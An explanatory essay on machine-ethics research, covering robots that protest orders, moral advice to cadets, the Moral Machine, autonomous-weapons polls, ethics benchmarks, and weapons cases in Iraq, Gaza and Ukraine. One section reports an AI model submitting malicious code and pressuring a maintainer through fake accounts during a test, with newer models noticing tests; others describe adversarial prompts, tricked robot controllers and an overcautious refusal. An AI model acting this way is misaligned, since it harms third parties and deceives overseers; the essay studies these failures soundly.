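A robot with moral judgement may sometimes have to object to an order. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz tested whether people would heed such an objection. Participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, including one that it had just built and said it was proud of. The robot obeyed some participants but protested to others that it had worked hard on the tower, and it acted more and more distressed if they insisted.

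In one experiment, participants told a robot to knock down a tower. Roughly half of those who heard the robot protest gave up and left the tower standing, while those who heard no protest had it knock the tower down. The participants who heard the protest also felt less comfortable giving the order.

The effect on people's behavior was large, but only some cans were at stake. The participants had little reason to insist, and some may have thought the experimenters wanted them to stop. A soldier who believes that his friends will die if the robot refuses would be harder to persuade. The robot's complaint was also about its own work, so the experiment doesn't show that people would listen to a *moral* reason.

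Follow-up studies looked at what made the protest work. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found no significant difference in how people responded to a small humanoid and a robot that didn't look human. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, found that a protest in words can work even if the robot doesn't speak them aloud. Emotional displays can also affect people without words. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments at Radboud University in which people felt guiltier about shaking a robot if it made crying sounds.

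A company could use the same trick to discourage people from cancelling a subscription. If a robot needs to object to an order, explaining what is wrong with the order would be more honest than pretending to be upset.

### Robots that give advice

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice from a robot that people had got to know. For three months, 62 US military cadets did command-and-control exercises with an assistant that helped with tasks such as checking targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

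The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers, with 4 million deaths. The cadets made a first choice, then got written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, and chose again. They then got the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

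| Advisor | Changed after the first advice | Of those, changed again after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 21 (48%) | 10 of 10 |
| Robot | 20 of 41 (49%) | 18 of 20 |

After the first advice, the median choice moved from 2 to 3 on the five-point scale, towards sacrificing more civilians. Of the 30 cadets who changed their minds, 16 eventually returned to their original choice and 14 settled on a different one.

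The robot and the human look equally persuasive, but with groups this small, the true rates could differ by 25 percentage points in either direction. Both also gave their advice in writing, which may have made them more alike than they would be in conversation. And no group chose three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. Still, it is a little worrying that so many changed their minds and then changed back within one session. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* similarly reports that an aggressive or a cautious AI swayed cadets playing drone operators.

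People say they would rather not take moral advice from a machine. Shryock, in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports a University of Kent study in which people consistently preferred human advisers even when the AI gave identical advice. But someone can dislike an adviser and still be influenced by it, so a hospital that asked its staff whether they trusted an AI moral adviser wouldn't learn much about how far it was changing their decisions.

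### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues launched in 2016. Visitors had to choose between two outcomes for a driverless car with failed brakes, such as killing three elderly passengers or killing two children on a crossing. The characters varied in nine ways, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

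In 2018 the team published an analysis of about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so roughly three choices in four favoured the young. Visitors also tended to spare people who were obeying the law and people of higher status. They only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

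The team then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were, and three clusters emerged:

- **Western**, including North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern**, including Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, where the preference for the young was much weaker.
- **Southern**, including Latin America, France and some former French territories, where people had a stronger preference for sparing the young and women, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

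The sample is enormous but not representative, because people chose to visit the site, and they were disproportionately young, male and well educated. A bigger sample would only make the estimate more precise for the kind of people who visit such websites.

A more serious criticism is that visitors had no way to say that age shouldn't matter. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that option in a 2020 study, and most wanted the car to treat people equally regardless of age, sex or status.

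An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 80 people out of 100 want the car to ignore age, 15 want it to spare the younger person and 5 the older. If everyone has to pick one, and 60 of the 80 reluctantly pick the younger person, the result is 75 to 25 in favour of the young. That is about what the Moral Machine found, although four out of five people in the example wanted the car to ignore age.

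The choices are also artificial because everyone knows exactly who will die. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) describes trolley problems as problems about justifying harm in a fixed scenario where someone will die whatever happens. A real car can usually brake earlier instead.

### Encoding the majority view, or ruling it out

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues tried to build the public's answers into a machine. They used the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to create a voting system. Their software estimates how each visitor would choose in cases the visitor never saw, and combines these estimates into a model of the whole group. When a self-driving car faces a new dilemma, the system picks the option the group would probably vote for.

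The German government's ethics commission on automated driving took almost the opposite approach in its rules of June 2017. The rules put human life above animals and property, which fits the Moral Machine's strongest preference, but in an unavoidable accident they strictly prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also stated that nobody can programme genuine choices between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. A 2021 German law on autonomous driving includes the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

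The commission was less clear about numbers. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The two positions can be consistent if the programming lowers everybody's risk in advance. Suppose four people will be in a crash, three on one side of the road and one on the other, and nobody knows who will be where. Each person has a three in four chance of being hit if the car always hits the group of three, and a one in four chance if it always hits the lone person. All four would have reason to accept the second rule beforehand. In practice, somebody who usually cycles alone would be the lone person more often than somebody who walks to work in a crowd.

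The commission has the better argument about personal features. Even if most people in a country preferred to spare the rich, that would not be a reason for a car to do so, and those who stood to lose could fairly object to putting the question to a vote. Many designers would accept this but still want to know what the public thinks, because a car can't save lives if people refuse to buy it. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan reported that 76% of participants in one of their surveys thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect its own passengers, so what they say they want depends on whether they are asked what is moral or what they would buy.

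Survey data seems most useful for questions that already have several acceptable answers, such as how often a care robot should remind someone to take her tablets. It's much less suited to deciding who has a right not to be killed. Surveys can also reveal considerations that designers have missed.

### What troops in Iraq told the US Army

Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave better than soldiers relies on a different kind of survey. In 2006 a US Army mental health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, and for the first time included questions on ethics. Some of the results were:

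- About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary.
- Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.
- 17% thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.
- Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

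Survey respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating someone. This finding is the best support in the survey for Arkin's proposal to leave anger out of the robot.

The survey is strong evidence that ordinary soldiers fall well short of the legal standard. It probably understates the problem, because soldiers have good reasons not to admit to misconduct on an army form. But most of the answers are about attitudes, and the misconduct in the first result is mainly kicking people and breaking their things. The survey doesn't give the rate at which soldiers unlawfully kill civilians, which is needed to compare them with armed robots.

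In other answers, over a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines did not agree that their superiors had made it clear they must not mistreat non-combatants. About 30% had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond. Better leadership and training could help with both problems, and would be cheaper and quicker than developing a robot that can recognise civilians.

### Polls on autonomous weapons

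Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite public opinion, partly because the law of war refers to "the dictates of public conscience". The polling company Ipsos has asked about these weapons several times for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In December 2020 it polled adults in 28 countries. Just over three in five opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and about one in five supported it. India was an exception, with more support than opposition. About two thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said they would be unaccountable.

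The question described weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and contrasted them with drones, for which humans make those choices. The description is accurate, but it omits any possible benefit and the alternative to using such weapons. The answers also predate the war in Ukraine and the spread of chatbots, so opinion may have shifted in either direction.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments, published in 2016, on how context affects Americans' support for autonomous weapons. People were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if it would protect American troops.

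In 2024 Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka published a survey experiment that separated three common objections to autonomous weapons: accidents, responsibility and dignity. Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. These results cast doubt on how firmly people hold the moral-line answer in the Ipsos poll. Many people may sincerely say that machines should never kill, yet change their minds if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

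People can oppose the autonomous weapons that exist and still accept one that makes fewer mistakes, because nobody has a machine with a proven record of making fewer. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the public supports these weapons and has only misunderstood the question. But a campaigner who says "the public wants a ban" and a contractor who says "the public wants safer weapons" could both find a poll to cite.

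Some people raise accountability without being prompted. One participant in the 2025 study *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* wrote that "individuals" who can't be held accountable shouldn't make moral decisions, which is close to Sparrow's argument. Others asked whose morality the programmer would use.

### From imagined robots to real ones

Most people in the Ipsos poll opposed weapons that attack without human intervention, but 80% of the participants in Malle's later studies thought the autonomous drone should launch its missile. The poll was about whether such weapons should exist in war at all. In the studies' story, the drone is already flying, the commanders have approved the strike and a bomber is about to kill people. Someone can reasonably oppose such weapons and still want the drone to stop the bomber, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

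A written story also leaves readers to imagine the robot, whose appearance can affect their judgement. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* describes a University of Helsinki study in which people read about a trolley-like dilemma and saw a picture of the human or robot that made the decision. They thought the same decision was less ethical when a very humanlike robot made it than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot did. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) changed only the robot's backstory, and found that people thought the robot knew more about right and wrong when the backstory included emotional abilities. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and also finds that humanlike behaviour and cultural context affect how far people see machines as moral agents.

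When participants judge "an advanced robot", they may be judging a robot from a film. This matters most for blame, since real robots often fail in ways that the stories leave out. A Cruise taxi, for example, lost track of a woman underneath it. A participant who reads that a robot "decided" to sacrifice someone doesn't learn how she would react to a failure like the taxi's.

Experiments with real robots help, but it is hard to give them serious stakes. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers had a humanoid robot called Robovie run a scavenger hunt, miscount the items and deny participants a $20 prize. Most participants argued with it, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. This is better evidence than reactions to a story, because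 participants were annoyed with a real machine that had cost them money. But losing $20 is much less serious than losing a relative, and the university extrapolates a long way from a scavenger hunt to the battlefield.

Researchers can't ethically stage a lethal mistake, but they could interview people after real accidents with driverless cars or medical software and compare their answers with the predictions of people who only read about such an accident. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has instead studied which decision-makers people would trust with difficult choices. For weapons, the most informative respondents would be civilians who live where armies use them. The main studies of lethal strikes have surveyed American internet users and cadets, who are much more likely to imagine themselves as the pilot than as a child endangered by the strike.

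## Measuring whether a machine decides ethically

An engineer who knows what people expect of a machine still has to test whether her own machine does it. She needs a standard for the right decision, which can be what most people would choose, what experts would choose, or what written rules require.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a patient refuses her tablets and a care robot accepts the refusal without telling anyone. Most of the public might want the robot to try once more, most doctors might accept the refusal, and the hospital's rules might require the robot to tell a nurse. The robot's decision would then match the doctors' view but not the public's, and it would break the rules, so the robot's score would depend on which standard the tester picked.

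Each standard also has a weakness. A majority can be prejudiced, experts disagree with each other, and a robot can provably follow rules that are wrong or incomplete.

### Agreement with people

The first proposal was the moral Turing test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described in 2000. In Turing's original test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversations are only about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't identify it more often than by chance.

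Allen and his co-authors saw that judges might identify a machine because it answered better than the person. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than they choose the person.

The two versions of the test can give different results. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of short moral judgements, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, without revealing the sources. The participants rated GPT-4's judgements higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness, so GPT-4 did well on the comparative version. It failed the original version, because the participants did better than chance when they were then asked which judgements came from a computer. GPT-4's higher ratings may partly reflect its writing style.

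In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early attempt to train a model directly on ordinary people's moral judgements. The training data contained about 1.7 million judgements, and people agreed with over 90% of the model's answers in the institute's tests. Visitors to the public demonstration soon found that adding a cheerful phrase to a question could reverse the model's verdict. For example, it rated genocide as acceptable if that would make everybody happy. Any test that reports only an average can hide errors this bad.

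### Matching one decision-maker: In the Moment

In 2022 DARPA started a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which competent people disagree. Its main example is battlefield triage, where a medic has several casualties and can't treat them all at once. The programme has three steps:

1. Researchers describe a human decision-maker by a set of measurable attributes, such as willingness to take risks.
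2. They adjust an algorithm until its choices match those attributes.
3. They show triage professionals the decisions of people and algorithms without revealing who made which, and ask whom they would delegate to.

Hu and colleagues studied the second step in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, or what people deserve. For example, if a gunman and a bystander have similar wounds, a medic who gives moral desert a lot of weight treats the bystander first. The researchers told several small open-source models which attribute to show, and whether to show it strongly or weakly. This brought the models' choices closer to the target without retraining, and combining several answers from one model brought them closer still.

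Another developer, the defence contractor CoVar, plans to use VectoredAI to fit AI systems to particular decision-makers based on similar attributes, according to a company announcement in the Manchester Times.

The method seems reasonable for triage when several choices are defensible and a commander wants a machine that chooses as her own medics would. But it only measures how closely the machine resembles someone, and people still have to decide whom it should resemble. An algorithm that perfectly copied a medic who neglects wounded enemies would get a perfect score, although the law of war requires medics to set priorities by medical need alone. The delegation step has a similar problem, because professionals may trust a decision-maker that shares their own bad habits. Hu and colleagues tested only whether the models matched the attributes, so their results don't show whether a medic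 would delegate to one.

### DARPA ASIMOV: difficulty and readiness

A second DARPA programme relies mainly on written rules: the law of war, rules of engagement and the commander's orders. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to measure the ethical difficulty of a mission and how ready a given autonomous system is to carry out a mission that difficult. For example, attacking a lone radar in the desert is ethically easy, but it is harder if the radar is beside a market, especially if the enemy has disguised it as an ambulance.

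The programme uses autonomous weapons as its test case because DARPA thinks they are the most demanding. It does not build weapons or write the software that controls them.

DARPA wanted "autonomy readiness levels" modeled on technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that runs from a basic idea to a system proven in use. There would be a set of levels for each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). A drone might then be at level 8 for reliability but only level 3 for governability, which includes whether people can switch it off. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) also extends the older scale to military AI, but requires a system to reach a minimum standard on every criterion.

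The comparison with technology readiness has limits, because a drone that behaved well over a desert may behave badly over a town, whereas an engine that has run for a thousand hours will probably run tomorrow. It therefore makes sense to rate the mission as well as the machine. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the project at the University of New South Wales, says in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that international debate about autonomous weapons has been too general, and that the project tries to assess particular systems.

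DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2024) put CoVar's contract at $8 million, and Kitware (2024) put its own at $3.9 million. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." The plan was for two 12-month phases.

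DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves:

- **Coverage** is the share of test cases that a benchmark can score accurately. The target was 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second.
- **Repeatability** is how often the benchmark returns the correct level when testers make small changes to a scenario. The target rose from 68% to 95%.
- **Compactness** is how far researchers can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage. It had no target at the start.

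The definition of repeatability requires a *correct* level, but DARPA's worked example only counts matching scores. If 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60%. By that measure, a benchmark that gave every drone the top score would be perfectly repeatable. Someone has to judge the drone's behaviour independently to check whether a score is correct. DARPA planned for government testers to do this, with advice from a separate ethics group.

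### What the programme has produced

CoVar has built software called GEARS. According to Space Daily, it represents a scenario and the commander's intentions as a graph of linked facts, and uses that graph to calculate a rating of the ethical challenge.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed public result, a benchmark that the team tried on a simulated drone. The work very probably comes from DARPA's ASIMOV programme, although the paper doesn't name it. DARPA funded the research, several of the team work at Kitware, and the paper uses ASIMOV's terms.

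REBAR breaks the Pentagon's five principles into smaller and smaller requirements, ending with 135 measurements that software can make in a simulation, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. For each measurement, testers rate each condition on a scale up to 100, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty. In an example about detecting vehicles, light rain rates 20, slightly thicker fog rates 30, and the hour and altitude rate higher, so the difficulty is 20.

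Diller and colleagues use the lowest rating as the overall difficulty because a success proves only that the drone can cope with the easiest condition. This is suitably cautious when the drone succeeds, but misleading when it fails. With no rain, the difficulty can't exceed 10, so a drone that misses a vehicle in thick fog on a dry evening appears to have failed one of the easiest tests. Rain and fog are also odd measures of *ethical* difficulty, although REBAR can also vary the number of bystanders.

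A drone's readiness score is the lowest difficulty among the measurements it passed, averaged over all runs. A separate confidence figure records how many it passed. The second column of numbers below is the paper's own example, and the first shows what would happen if the drone passed everything:

| | Passes everything | Fails the easiest measurement in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in run 1 | 30 | 30 |
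| Score in run 2 | 30 | 50 |
| Average score | 30 | 40 |
| Confidence | 100% | 83% |

The failure raises the drone's readiness score from 30 to 40, because the easiest measurement no longer lowers it. An officer who looked only at this score would buy the worse drone. Diller and colleagues point out this effect and rely on the confidence figure to reveal the failure.

Diller and colleagues ran the benchmark on a quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar and marked them. Across 215 set-ups, it was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in scenarios rated low in difficulty. They conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

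This result is useful to a buyer but unsurprising. The listed conditions for marking a target are that the drone is confident about it, has seen it from several angles and has labelled it consistently. None of these concerns who is standing nearby. The benchmark therefore revealed that a rule was missing, and running it on a drone whose designers had tried to protect bystanders would be more informative.

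The Air Force laboratory that manages CoVar's contract announced the contract in October 2024, so a 24-month schedule would have ended around autumn 2026. No finished set of readiness levels appears to be public. So far the programme has shown that researchers can turn ethical requirements into repeatable tests, but not that a high score predicts lawful behaviour in war.

Philosophers at West Point test the commander instead of the machine. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training software that gives cadets an ethical score for how they use autonomous weapons in a tactical exercise. This approach suits anyone who thinks responsibility should stay with people, but it raises the same questions about who sets the scoring.

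### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models that control robots recognise unsafe or undesirable actions. Their scores depend mostly on whether they agree with people. The benchmark is unrelated to the military programme of the same name.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first version of their benchmark partly from ordinary photographs taken by robots and people at work. A language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. The language model then writes several instructions for the robot, some harmless and some not, and people vote on which are undesirable. Other questions are based on injury reports from American hospitals and on science fiction.

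The researchers also tested written constitutions, which are lists of rules placed before each question. Software generated many of them. It wrote a rule to prevent each dangerous situation, searched for a case in which the rule would give the wrong result, and amended the rule to cover that case. For instance, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

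They tried each constitution on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in two ways. In normal use, they simply asked their questions. In the adversarial test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. These are the shares of answers that matched the human votes:

| Constitution | Normal use | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
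| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The long constitution's 128 rules ran to almost 300,000 characters, but in normal use they did slightly worse than the two lines. They did much better when somebody had tampered with the model's idea of good and bad, because a specific rule such as "stay inside the fence" leaves little to reinterpret. Comparing the results with the score for no constitution exaggerates the benefit of having one. In that test the researchers asked whether an action was undesirable, so a model that followed their instruction to swap good and bad was bound to get most answers wrong.

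They also used the model to check commands from another model that attackers had tricked, much as Arkin's governor checks proposed attacks. The checker caught the dangerous driving commands in all seven situations when the researchers asked it to reason first and warned it about tricks. But every command in that test was dangerous, so a useless checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. In a live demonstration with a constitution, the model was too strict and wouldn't allow a knife near a banana because the fruit was fragile.

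Later versions concentrate on physical safety, where it is easier to agree on the right answer. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1:

- Those three models identified the likeliest injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average.
- The best model judged how an action would affect the danger correctly 74% of the time.
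- Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the last moment to prevent an injury in a video to within half a second in 56% of cases.
- When models had to choose objects in a picture that a particular robot could safely handle, they broke the robot's stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

The scores fall as the questions get closer to what a robot has to do. A model may correctly identify that a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth is at risk of poisoning, but be much less reliable at judging whether telling his grandmother is enough.

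These models are over a year old, and Google DeepMind has since released a stronger one for robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone approached and restarted it once the area was clear. Training may account for part of such gains, because Google trained an earlier generation of its robot models on questions of this type (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Such training is a good way to make a robot safer, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how the robot would handle dangers the questions don't cover.

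Google DeepMind launched ASIMOV-Agentic with the new model in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model that directs a robot can refuse tasks that break its limits, stop in an emergency, avoid attempting tasks the robot probably can't do, and ask a person when instructions are unclear. This is closer to testing conduct, since the model has to decide whether the robot acts. Asking a person would also help a care robot with many of the dilemmas in machine ethics, if the person answers.

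None of this certifies a robot for a particular job. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model, but a hospital also needs to know what the whole robot may do there. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

### Do good answers predict good conduct?

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It concerned a test that July in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

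Researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but it did not attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model would have earned credit for that answer on a test made up of moral questions.

One possible explanation is that a direct question draws attention to the moral issue, while an agent mid-task is working towards a goal. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) is consistent with this. It finds that language models become worse at refusing harmful requests when they work as agents, and links this to the descriptions of software tools in their instructions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may therefore accept it once it has the means to carry it out.

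Robots have the same problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, notes that models that excel at writing code often do badly on safety when they control drones. It also describes an attack experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling a real robot arm, completed the harmful action in all five tasks. Researchers tried each task only once, so the experiment doesn't give a reliable rate, but it shows that a very capable model can be unsafe in control of a robot.

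In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish giving appropriate moral answers from giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model's appropriate answers may be weaker evidence of moral competence than they appear, since the model may simply be repeating something similar from its training data.

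Testers can check whether a robot responds to morally relevant details by changing one detail of a case at a time. If a patient refuses her tablets, the robot's decision should stay the same if she has a different name, but it may need to change if she has a fever and doesn't know where she is. A model that has only memorised "respect refusals" will get the second case wrong. The test doesn't require the model to have feelings or a conscience, so it can be useful even to people who doubt that machines can make real moral judgements.

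The UK institute's replays tested conduct more directly, by giving the model a task and recording what it did. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may therefore reflect better values, or better behavior when the models detect a test.

More realistic tests would help, and so would comparing test results with records of supervised use. Suppose a care robot correctly refuses 98% of dangerous requests in tests but only 80% during its first month on a ward. The hospital should act on the lower figure and then find out what was different about the ward.

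## Autonomous weapons in use and the rules on them

Armies have for decades used weapons that choose targets or help people choose them, so some of the evidence on these weapons comes from war. The three cases below are among the best documented. None of the machines is known to have reasoned about ethics, but in each case we can reasonably guess whether an ethical check like Arkin's governor would have changed the outcome.

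### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and it can fire with an operator's approval or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18. The Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot died.

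The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq might have had. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot unit hadn't loaded the codes for one of the signals it could check. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired, as their rules allowed. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its course changed.

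So the system classified the object, and people decided to fire at it. In the F/A-18 case, the firing seems to have been automatic too. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, says in *Army of None* (2018) that the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge told the crew to ready the launchers but didn't order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready.

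A Defense Science Board review in 2005 found that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, almost certainly with success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same war. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of the alarms would have been false. A crew trained to trust such a system will sometimes kill people on its own side, even though the software identifies almost every aircraft correctly.

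An ethical governor would probably have approved both attacks, because its input would have identified each target as an incoming missile, and no law of war protects a missile. A rule that made the crew wait for confirmation from another sensor might have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waits may die if the missile is real. As with the Cruise taxi, people can decide in advance how much risk the crew should accept to protect friendly pilots. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and more control for operators.

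### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel's military had used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it flagged up to 37,000 people as suspects. Lavender only identified suspects; officers approved targets, and others planned and carried out the strikes.

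The officers described this approval as cursory. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. They said the army had checked a sample of the software's choices and found about 90% of them correct, and that commanders then allowed its wide use. They also said the army permitted a strike on a junior militant even if it would kill 15 or 20 civilians.

Israel's military disputes much of this. It said that the system is a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and that the military doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders assess each strike for proportionality and don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

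No outside body is known to have examined the software or the strike records, so the 20-second and 90% figures come from anonymous witnesses. The civilian limit has some separate support from a December 2024 New York Times report that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day.

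If the officers are right, commanders made the most important decisions. They chose to accept a 10% error rate, spend very little time looking for mistakes, and permit many civilian deaths for a low-value target. At that rate, the software would have wrongly marked up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people, though nobody outside the military knows how many of them became targets.

Arkin's governor would have done little about this. With a limit of 20 civilian deaths, its fourth check would have approved a strike expected to kill 18. It could have enforced a stricter limit or required more than 90% certainty, but the commanders who wanted more targets could have relaxed those settings too. Its main benefit would have been a record of which rule permitted each strike and who had set it.

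If the officers are right, a person was in the loop but had little real control. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) covers a US congressional hearing where Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, gave a similar warning about approval buttons. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing to consider how a system fails in a particular place and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is.

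### Drones in Ukraine that lose contact

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio signals so heavily that pilots often lose contact with a drone shortly before it hits. Developers have therefore added software that completes the attack. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and if the signal disappears, the drone tracks the target with its camera and steers into it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's chance of a successful attack from 10–20% to 70–80%.

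When a person chooses the target and the machine decides how to reach it, the weapon is much like an ordinary guided missile. The division was less clear in Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could also identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras after they lost the signal.

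Whether any drone in the war chooses targets entirely on its own is the least documented question. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, which Russia has used since February 2025, can do this. Just Security notes a similar dispute about the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. A 2021 UN report described attacks carried out on retreating forces without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call the weapon fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

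Once these drones lose their signal, the pilot can't call off the attack. A drone that loses its signal 500 metres from the target and flies at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to arrive. In that time a soldier may put his hands up, or an ambulance may stop beside a targeted lorry. A pilot who still had a picture could turn the drone away. There seems to be no thoroughly investigated public case of a drone killing someone in this way, probably because the explosion usually destroys the drone and the pilot doesn't see the strike.

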